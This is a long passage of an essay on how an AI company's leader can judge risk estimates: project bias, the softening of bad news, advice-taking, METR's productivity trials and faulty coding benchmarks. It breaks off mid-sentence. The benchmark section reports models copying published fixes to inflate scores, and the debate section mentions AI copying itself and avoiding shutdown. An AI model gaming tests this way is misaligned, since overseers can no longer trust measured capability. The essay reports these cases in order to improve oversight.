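Predictions based only on the students' own record would also have been wrong. They would have been too pessimistic, because the students finished the tutorial much earlier than usual.

The observers had seen each student's own prediction, along with the student's plans, past record or both, and still expected the work to take three days longer than the student did. Of the observers who saw only the plans, 59% mentioned possible obstacles, compared with 10% of the students doing the work. On average, the observers were 1.7 days too pessimistic and the students 1.3 days too optimistic, so the experiment gives no reason to think that outsiders are more accurate. The midpoint of the two average predictions is 7.0 days, very close to the actual average, which is some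 support for combining inside and outside estimates as the chief executive did earlier. For any single project, the combined estimate could still be far from the actual time.

The way a leader asks for an estimate can make her staff more optimistic. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some software professionals how much effort a piece of work would need, and others how much of it they could complete in a set number of hours. The second group's answers implied much lower estimates for the same work. The researchers class this as anchoring, in which people's answers shift toward a number in the question. So "How long will the safeguards take?" is probably a better question than "What can you have ready by March?"

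Researchers have documented this bias for a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a later paper on the subject. The size of the bias varies, though. In the groups that Buehler and colleagues left to predict in their own way, people took between about 1.2 and 1.8 times as long as they had expected, so an AI company can't take a correction factor from these students and apply it to a training run. The students also worked alone on familiar kinds of task. An AI company has project managers and records of earlier models, which might reduce the bias, but it often tries things nobody has done before, for which it has no close record.

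The bias harms safety most when it affects the schedule for safeguards, because the model may then be ready before they are, and the company will be under pressure to release it without them.

### Bad news on its way up

Even when the people doing the work make a good estimate, their leader may never see it. HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, failed badly at its launch in October 2013. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* recounts that an outside consulting firm reportedly gave a clear warning in late March, and that some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track.

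Researchers call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) describes an experiment about a troubled software project. The researchers varied how much damage would follow if the participant kept quiet and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. Their model accounted for a significant part of the differences in people's reluctance to report. It also suggested that people approach the decision to tell someone inside the organisation differently from the decision to tell an outsider.

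Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly, with mixed results. People who thought that somebody ought to report the bad news again felt more responsible for doing so, though only inside the organisation. But a stronger sense of responsibility made people more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, the opposite of the original finding. People who saw the project as riskier also didn't necessarily think that anyone should report its status. Petter and colleagues suggest that corporate scandals, and the laws that followed them, may have changed how people react.

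The mum effect, people's reluctance to report bad news, looks real, but the theory of what causes it is shaky. A chief executive shouldn't assume that her staff will speak up once the danger is great enough. She also has reason to let them report problems without going through their line managers, because in the replication the people who felt most responsible were the most reluctant to tell those managers.

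*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) found that employees can be more likely to report a problem when an outside supplier is at fault, provided the supplier can't hide the problem completely. The results also suggest that managers can encourage reporting by stressing how little time remains to fix defects before delivery. Staff at an AI company might therefore report a fault in a test they had bought more readily than one in their own training method, even though their knowledge of their own method is the hardest to replace.

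Simply asking for bad news may achieve little. In *Spoiling the party* (2025), an online experiment with 1,512 participants, a "sender" could pay a small cost to tell a "receiver" that a profitable choice would do harm. Senders passed on more information when the harm was larger, but they mostly followed their own feelings about the charity involved. They largely ignored receivers' requests to know or not to know, even when the receiver could punish them. This suggests that a leader who wants warnings should appoint people who care about the danger themselves, and rely less on saying that she welcomes bad news. Saying so may still do some good, because an employee has much more reason to heed a boss's request than an anonymous player has to heed a receiver's.

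People who are reluctant to pass on bad news don't have to suppress it. They can soften it. Suppose the engineers at the chief executive's company put the probability of disaster at 6%, and their estimate goes through four managers before it reaches her:

- The team leader thinks one of the engineers' assumptions is too gloomy, and writes 4.5%.
- The department manager counts a safeguard that is due next month as already working, and writes 3.4%.
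- The director leaves out a test with an ambiguous result, and writes 2.5%.
- The vice president assumes that the engineers added a safety margin, takes it off, and writes 1.9%.

Each manager has cut the risk estimate by about a quarter and could defend the cut. The chief executive, who would pause above 5%, hears roughly 2% and continues, even though the people closest to the model believed the risk was above 5%. She could have learned this by talking to the engineers, without an outside estimate.

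Real managers don't all lean the same way. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a study of 56 experienced software project managers, who wrote biased reports 60% of the time and were more than twice as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic. If the ratio is exactly two to one, a manager's report is accurate 40% of the time, too optimistic 40% of the time and too pessimistic 20% of the time. If all four layers behave like this independently, and every distortion is the same size, the report that reaches the top is accurate only 22% of the time, too optimistic 59% of the time and too pessimistic 19% of the time. Opposite distortions sometimes cancel, but the optimism still builds up from layer to layer. It would build up faster if the managers all knew what their chief executive hoped to hear.

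These studies concern software projects, where trouble eventually becomes obvious because the product is late or doesn't work. An AI model's danger may stay uncertain for years. That makes softening easier to get away with and harder to tell apart from honest disagreement, since a director who leaves out an ambiguous test may be right to do so. Other differences favour AI companies. They may have fewer layers of management, and some of their employees joined because they were worried about AI, which makes them more like the senders who cared about the charity. The experiments can't show how these differences balance out. Using independent reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because auditors of software projects have explained in interviews why they too sometimes chose to keep quiet.

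### Feeling faster with AI

People can also misjudge work that they have just finished. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 programmers, who had worked for an average of five years on the large, well-known software projects in the trial. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

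The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. For a job that takes an hour without AI, that is equivalent to expecting it to take 46 minutes with AI and believing afterwards that it took 48, when it actually took 71.

Outside experts predicted the result less accurately than the developers did. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted a time saving of 39% and the machine learning experts 38%, so bringing in outside experts would have made the estimate worse.

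The researchers took their timings from the developers' own reports on each task, so the developers reported times that added up to a slowdown and still believed AI had sped them up. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they couldn't observe how long a task would have taken without AI. Anthropic's staff have to guess at the same kind of comparison for a whole company when they judge whether AI has doubled the speed of progress.

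Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel quicker, although the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were trading speed for ease.

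There are good reasons not to apply the 19% slowdown to other settings. These developers knew their code extremely well, and their projects had high standards and averaged over a million lines of code, which all make it harder for an AI tool to help. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant says he held back tasks he didn't want to risk doing without AI, as well as big open-ended tasks where AI might have helped most. He could believe that AI had slowed him down in early 2025, but found a slowdown much less believable once newer models were out, and he warned against citing the result even three months later.

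The trial was also small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown, and this covers only chance variation within that trial. The true effect might be different with other developers, projects and tools. A later reanalysis tried to allow for this by using figures for how much results vary between trials in medicine and economics. With the economics figures, the average effect across such trials could plausibly be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. The width of that range comes almost entirely from the economics figures, because a single trial can't show how much trials differ. The estimated probability that AI slowed developers down on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. The reanalysis still makes it hard to treat the slowdown as a general fact, even about the tools of early 2025.

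In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

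At face value, AI had gone from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up, but METR calls its data an unreliable guide to the size of the effect, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

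If developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, an experiment can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand, on which AI saves 4%, and two that each take twenty hours by hand but two hours with AI. If he submits only the first eight, the experiment finds a saving of 4%. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts his time from 80 hours to about 42, a saving of 47%. The example is extreme, and METR notes that the problem seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. METR still thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but cannot say by how much.

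This reasoning relies partly on the developers' beliefs about where AI helps, which the original trial showed can be badly wrong. Those beliefs were still somewhat informative in one analysis of the follow-up data, where the tasks on which developers expected AI to save at least an hour had an estimated speed-up of 12%, compared with 5% for the rest.

The 19% slowdown was measured with models that companies have since replaced. The gap between felt and measured speed is more likely to persist, because developers using newer tools still can't observe how long the same task would have taken without them. That gap has yet to be cleanly replicated. Developers in the follow-up again reported much larger gains than METR measured, but the measured gains were probably too low, so some of the gap may not be the developers' error.

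Records from ordinary workplaces suggest another cause of the gap. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. Developers notice the time they save themselves, while the added work of checking their code falls to colleagues. Each developer can therefore report truthfully that AI has made them faster even though the team as a whole has sped up much less.

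None of these studies measured the error at an AI company. Staff there use newer models than anyone else, know better how to get good work out of them, and spend much of their time on experiments rather than maintaining old code. AI may really make them much faster, but they may also have more reason to believe in a product they built. If they do overestimate how much it helps, the error would at least push a safety board toward caution.

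A company could repeat METR's trial on its own staff, using its newest model and logging every task. It would probably face the same refusals, but stronger ones, because employees would have to give up better tools for half of their work. The company would also have to accept slower research while the trial ran.

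## Experiments on how decision-makers weigh advice and persist with projects

### How far people move toward advice

By the time an outside estimate reaches a chief executive, she usually has a view already, often from her own staff. Psychologists measure how far people in this position change their minds with the judge-adviser experiment. A participant (the judge) writes down an estimate, sees somebody else's estimate, and may then revise her own. The researchers then calculate how much weight she gave the advice:

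weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and let them revise their answers after seeing an adviser's estimate. In the first study, 30 students each answered 15 questions and gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, meaning they moved 27% of the way toward it. At that weight, a student who first said 1905 and then saw an estimate of 1830 would move 20 years, to 1885. Moving halfway would have brought her to 1867 or 1868, much closer to the correct date of 1869.

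The midpoint isn't always so close, but the judges had no good reason to favour their own estimates. Their first estimates were wrong by 56 years on average, while those of their advisers, who were also students, were wrong by 50. Even so, 28 of the 30 judges gave advice less than half the weight on average.

Other researchers have found much the same. Yaniv cites Harvey and Fischer's *Taking advice* (1997), an earlier experiment in which people moved 20% to 30% of the way toward their advisers. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2022), Bailey, Leon and colleagues pooled 129 sets of data from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because they found signs that journals had published too few studies with low weights, and because researchers usually count people who move away from the advice as having ignored it.

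Many of these participants were students working for small rewards. Yaniv paid about $0.30 for each answer that was more accurate than average. But Bailey and colleagues found no sign that the type of participant made a difference. Their data include 199 professionals in Chile and the Netherlands, who gave advice an average weight of 0.40. Those professionals were estimating the cost of holidays and furniture, though, and had no project of their own to defend.

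If the chief executive starts from her staff's 2% risk of disaster and moves 27% of the way to the outsiders' 10%, she ends at 4.2%, which is below her break-even point of 5%, so she continues. If she hears the outsiders first, adopts their 10%, and moves 27% of the way to her staff's figure, she ends at 7.8% and pauses. Her decision therefore depends on which estimate she hears first. People in the experiments made their own first estimates, and she may hold someone else's less firmly. Still, she would do well to ask for both figures at the same time.

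### Who discounts advice most

In Yaniv's second study, the better-informed half of 48 students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate but only 0.17 to advice far from it. The less-informed half gave advice roughly equal weight at every distance. If AI researchers behave like these students, those who know a model best will give an outside estimate the least weight when it differs most from their own, which is also when they would lose most by wrongly ignoring it. Still, it is reasonable for people who know more to take less advice, and a very different estimate is sometimes a mistake.

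Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the adviser's. If he is right, outsiders should send their reasoning as well as a number. Knowing how good the adviser is doesn't seem to be enough to make people weigh advice well. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen, with advice from computer programs. Even when participants were told how accurate and well calibrated they and their advisers were, they gave their own judgement too much weight, and they missed the most benefit from advice when the adviser was good.

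*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends this habit, arguing that experiments look at too narrow a problem because outside the laboratory, people who trust others too easily can come to serious harm. A chief executive has some reason to be wary if the outside estimate comes from a competitor who would gain from her pause. The defence is much weaker when the estimate comes from an evaluator who gains nothing from either answer.

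People may also listen more when the stakes are high. Experienced judges in *Taking advice* took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility in case they were wrong. But a leader who mainly wants to share the blame might choose an adviser for reputation rather than knowledge.

Yaniv found that the exact weight people gave advice made little difference to accuracy. Advice cut the average error in his first study from 56 years to 45. If the students had increased the weight by 0.17, which would have raised the average weight to the ideal, their errors would have fallen by only another 3% to 6%. So a leader gets most of the benefit by considering a second opinion, but the exact weight still matters when her estimate is as close to the break-even point as the chief executive's.

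The advice also has to contain new information to improve an estimate. In Yaniv's third study, a computer made up the advice by adding years to each student's own estimate or subtracting them. The 76 students gave this advice about as much weight as the first group had given real advice, but it barely improved their accuracy. Similarly, an outside reviewer who slightly adjusts the conclusion of the company's risk report could leave a leader feeling that she had consulted somebody without making her estimate any better.

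How good an adviser seems also matters. Bailey and colleagues found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested expertise. They conclude that people respond to an adviser's apparent accuracy, not his actual accuracy. This is a little too strong, because they could code actual accuracy for only 35% of their results and left it out of the analysis that compared the different influences. It seems safe to say that a good description can give an adviser more influence than his accuracy justifies.

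Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) write in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that people form a view of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation is probably easier to lose than to gain. An evaluator who raises one false alarm may therefore lose influence that several correct warnings won't restore.

### Why confident advisers are persuasive

People also judge advisers by how sure they sound. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students saw the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence also influenced how many of his forecasts they thought had come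 true.

Trusting confident people can be reasonable when there is nothing else to go on. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* reports an experiment in which pairs of people had to agree on an answer. Those with strong evidence were the first to suggest an answer almost three times as often as those with weak evidence. But whoever spoke first tended to persuade the other, even when the evidence was weak. A chief executive can remove the advantage of speaking first by collecting everyone's estimate in writing before the meeting starts.

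Advisers' confidence is a worse guide to their accuracy when they have interests of their own or when the subject is hard. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* warns that on complex issues, experts may be reluctant to sound certain while people with a superficial understanding are convinced they are right. Outside evaluators who are honest about the limits of their tests may therefore lose an argument to a manager who mentions no limits.

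Competition can make this worse. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes a confidence "arms race" in which politicians try to appear surer than their rivals. Two research teams competing for the same computing power have a similar incentive, which will press the more careful team to drop its caveats.

### What happens when errors become visible

The preference for confident people can reverse once they make a visible mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* reports two experiments from 2007 on how errors affect trust in witnesses. In the first, as described in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students read a version of a courtroom transcript in which a key witness was either certain or unsure. The students found the certain witness more credible, unless the transcript showed that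 the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half. In that case, they found the unsure witness more credible.

In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both had been wrong about something else that day, then believed the unsure one. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they see how well the two match, and then trust whoever had good grounds for their beliefs.

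However, a record of errors doesn't always have this effect. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people online to choose between two candidates to be their partner for a quiz with a chance of winning $50. Some participants read a statement from each candidate about how well he had done in a practice round. Others watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round, but one sprawled in his chair and spoke boldly while the other looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

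| How the candidate showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate at first | Chose him after seeing both scores |
|---|---|---|
| In a written statement | 68% | 40% |
| In posture and voice | 69% | 67% |

The candidate who had claimed in writing to be excellent lost his advantage, while the one who had only looked confident kept nearly all of it. A repeat with 201 people gave similar results. Tenney and colleagues' explanation is that nobody can prove a man with a loud voice was claiming anything in particular. The participants were strangers choosing a partner for a small prize, and a chief executive who has worked with a manager for years has more evidence to judge him by. But if she judges a risk by how relaxed the manager looked in a meeting, she will find it hard to hold his manner against him later.

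Most internal risk estimates never get a test like the practice round. If the company pauses, nobody finds out what would have happened. If it continues, the chance that nothing goes wrong is 98% if the risk is 2% and 90% if the risk is 10%, so a safe outcome is only weak evidence for the lower estimate. A manager who is always confident that the next model is safe can therefore be wrong for years without anyone noticing, and he will keep winning arguments because he is confident.

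The chief executive can score the smaller claims that lead her staff to forecast a disaster, even though she can't score the forecast itself. For example, they might say that a model will fail a certain test, or that outside testers will need more than a week to get around a safeguard. Suppose a manager makes twenty such claims, says he is 95% sure of each, and gets fifteen right. If the claims were independent and each really had a 95% chance of being right, he would do that badly only about one time in 400. Twenty claims are enough to expose serious overconfidence, though a manager who predicts test results well may still be a poor judge of catastrophes.

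### Persisting with a project that is going badly

A leader who approved a project also has her own past decision to defend. In 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive deciding how to spend a company's research money. Some first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. All of them then read how the chosen division had performed since, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

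Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. Students whose division had done well, or whose division someone else had chosen, gave it about $8 million to $9 million. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and Staw attributed it to people's wish to justify their earlier choices.

A more charitable explanation is that students who had picked a division presumably thought it was the better one, whereas students who inherited the choice had no such opinion. Someone who already thinks well of a division can reasonably need more bad news before giving up on it.

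The effect is also less reliable than its reputation. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek found little evidence of it in seven experimental comparisons, some of which repeated earlier work. However, a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people responsible for the original decision persist more on average, though most of the experiments it covered used students and imaginary money.

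The strongest objection is that continuing can be the right decision while information is still arriving. Suppose a project needs another $10 million, has a 30% chance of success, and would be worth $25 million if it worked. The expected return is $7.5 million, less than the cost, so the company should not commit the full $10 million. But suppose the company would learn whether the project will work after spending the first $2 million. It then has a 70% chance of losing $2 million and a 30% chance of gaining $15 million, for an expected gain of $3.1 million, so it should spend the $2 million. An outsider who saw only the bad results so far might mistake this for stubbornness.

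The money already spent is not part of that calculation. A leader can check her own reasoning by asking whether she would fund the next stage if she had taken over the project yesterday. She should also write down which result would end the project, because otherwise there is always one more stage that might settle the question. At an AI company, a billion dollars already spent on training a model is no reason to release it after a worrying test. A leader who ordered a pause could likewise become attached to that decision and continue the pause after the evidence for it is gone.

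### Separating the person who decides from the person who reviews

If people defend their own decisions, somebody else should review them. The best evidence that this matters outside the laboratory is a 1997 study by Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput of 132 California banks over nine years. When senior managers left, their banks tended to set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. Apparently the managers who had made or approved the loans had been slower to admit the losses.

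These managers had real money and careers at stake, but they were not randomly assigned to stay or leave. A bank with many bad loans may be more likely to lose its managers. New managers also have a reason to write off too much, because they can blame their predecessor for the losses and take credit for the recovery. An AI company that assigns a model's review to someone new should therefore expect less loyalty to the original decision, but not necessarily a neutral judgement.

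### Imagining failure and arguing the other side

A leader who has no one to hand the review to, or who wants the original team to find its own mistakes, can run a pre-mortem, in which the team imagines that the project has already failed and explains why. This makes it easier to mention threats without seeming disloyal. The method draws on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who asked people to explain events. People gave longer explanations, with more specific episodes, when the researchers described an event as certain. Whether the event was set in the past or the future mattered less.

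A chief executive may learn more from a pre-mortem, in which she tells her staff "The model caused a serious accident in March. What happened?", than from asking what could go wrong. Her staff may list more reasons this way, but some of the threats may not be real. Beth Veinott and colleagues found that students who did a pre-mortem on a plan lost more confidence in it than students who criticised it in other ways. That loss of confidence helps an overconfident team but could harm other teams.

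Another remedy is to consider the opposite. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty research on both sides. They told some students to be fair and unbiased, but these students still rated the research that supported their views more highly. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and these students showed less bias. Staff who accept a reassuring safety test could likewise ask whether they would have trusted the same test if it had shown danger. This takes almost no effort, and it addresses the habit of looking for mistakes only in alarming results.

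Leaders can also organise disagreement by having one group attack a plan or two groups argue for opposite plans. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with ordinary consensus-seeking, using groups of MBA students working on a business case. Both methods produced better recommendations, but the consensus groups were happier with the process and keener to keep working together. A later experiment with managers from a large company also favoured organised disagreement, although they too worked on a case rather than their own company's decisions. An AI company that relies on organised disagreement should therefore expect its staff to like it less than consensus-seeking meetings.

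### Two camps argue about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people with opposing views to debate whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The eleven skeptics were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the eleven concerned participants were experts on the subject. They read, argued online and talked on video calls over eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

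The two groups hardly converged. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted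 long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would become less worried if it was no. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

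Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The institute illustrates how much a good crux can matter with a skeptic whose estimate starts at 1%, rises to 3.4% if the event happens and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't. A concerned participant with an equally informative question of his own might go from 25% to either 6% or 30%. One piece of evidence can therefore change one person's estimate a lot without much reducing the disagreement between the groups.

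The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the concerned group. The participants were also arguing about what would happen over the rest of the century. A chief executive's staff and outside evaluators may disagree less, and about something easier to test, such as whether one model can carry out an attack. The chief executive should still ask each side, before the results come in, what evidence would change its mind. If the two sides name different things, she needs to test both.

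The chief executive may not need the two groups to agree on the probability. One skeptic thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The chief executive's break-even point is 5%, so the concerned group's estimate of 20% favours pausing and the skeptics' 0.12% favours continuing. If the loss from a disaster were a thousand times the loss from a pause, the break-even point would fall to 0.1%, and both estimates would favour pausing.

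## Tests of AI systems: where measured capability and actual capability differ

Suppose the staff tell our chief executive that the new model scored 80% on a programming test. She may treat this as a measurement rather than an opinion, and see no need for a second one. But she has learned only that, with one set-up, the model's answers satisfied one grader on 80% of one set of tasks. To conclude anything about what the model could do in her company or in an attacker's hands, she has to assume four things:

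- The tasks are fair, resemble the work she cares about, and were new to the model.
- The staff got the best out of the model.
- The grader accepts good work and rejects bad work.
- Success on the test carries over to real work, which is usually longer and less clearly defined.

Each assumption can fail in ways that make the score too high or too low.

### Faulty tasks and copied answers

Some of the best evidence about faulty tests comes from SWE-bench, a family of programming tests based on bugs already fixed in public software projects. The model gets the bug report and the code as it was before the fix. Its own fix must then pass all the hidden automated tests that came with the original one. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

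Many of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Often the hidden tests required a detail that the bug report didn't mention. In one case they required a function called "get_annotation", so a model that fixed the bug with a function under any other name failed.

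That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faults in the test may therefore explain much of the models' apparent remaining weakness.

The same audit also found errors that made scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting from a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that setting, but the bug report didn't explicitly ask for it. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, presumably because they had seen them in training. Nobody could say whether these errors outweighed the ones that made the 80.9% too low, and OpenAI stopped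 reporting the test.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder test with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review run mostly by AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers judged 34.1% broken in a separate review. The company estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% is right, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It could have guessed what the tests required, submitted an incomplete fix that weak tests accepted, or already known the answer.

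Some models raised their coding test scores by looking up the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that when Cursor, which makes a code editor, blocked access to the published fixes, a recent Claude model's score fell by more than ten points, while an older one's barely changed. Cursor sells a model that competes with Claude, but that model's score fell even further. If newer models are better at finding answers, test scores will overstate capability more over time and make progress look faster than it is.

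*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a thorough attempt by researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI to repair the test. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspect tasks, and the researchers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 (66%). This is far more than OpenAI's 30%, partly because the researchers counted every task for which they changed a file, even slightly.

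| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or test computer at fault | 247 | Too low |
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 141 | Too low |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Too high |
| Instructions give away the answer | 22 | Too high |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Too low |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Faults that could make a correct solution fail outnumber those that could let an incorrect one pass by about seven to one, although many of the grading faults may never have changed a result. Copying, by contrast, raised scores. On 351 of the tasks it solved, one leading model had copied the published fix word for word from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so copying had hidden a real inability on about a third. A leader who learns that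 a model cheated on a task shouldn't conclude that it couldn't have done the task honestly.

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain. The score shows that it is very good at such tasks, but leaves almost no room to measure whether the next model is better. Staff can't use a test that models have nearly mastered to argue that a new model is still below a danger threshold.

The choice of tasks can also change which model scores higher. On the full set, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 94.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 93.2%. On a separate group of 51 hard tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 58.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scores 88.2%. The two models ran with different supporting software, which may account for some of the gap.

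### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Even a sound automatic grader checks only what its tests cover. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers were not told whether a human or an AI model had written each fix. They would have accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so their standard was stricter or less consistent than the original one.

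METR allowed for this by counting 68% as a full score. Even so, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. With a gap of 24 points, a model with an automatic score of 58% would have an adjusted score of 34%. Maintainers would then accept about 23 of every 100 fixes it submitted (34% of 68%), far fewer than the 58 a manager might expect from the automatic score.

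Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, but others broke other code or failed to fix the bug. METR had made a similar but smaller comparison in 2025, with one model and 18 larger tasks, which its own staff reviewed. The later result is more convincing because the projects' maintainers did the reviewing.

The models had only one attempt, though, while a human programmer would normally revise a fix after criticism. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim the models are incapable of acceptable work. The newest model it included was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

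The maintainers' standard suits a decision about usefulness better than one about danger. Code that attacks a computer system has to work, but its style doesn't matter, so the automatic score may be more accurate for a safety board.

### Agents attempt unpublished research

Fixing bugs is also a small part of what an AI researcher does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the job. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model was given before. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote the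 two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

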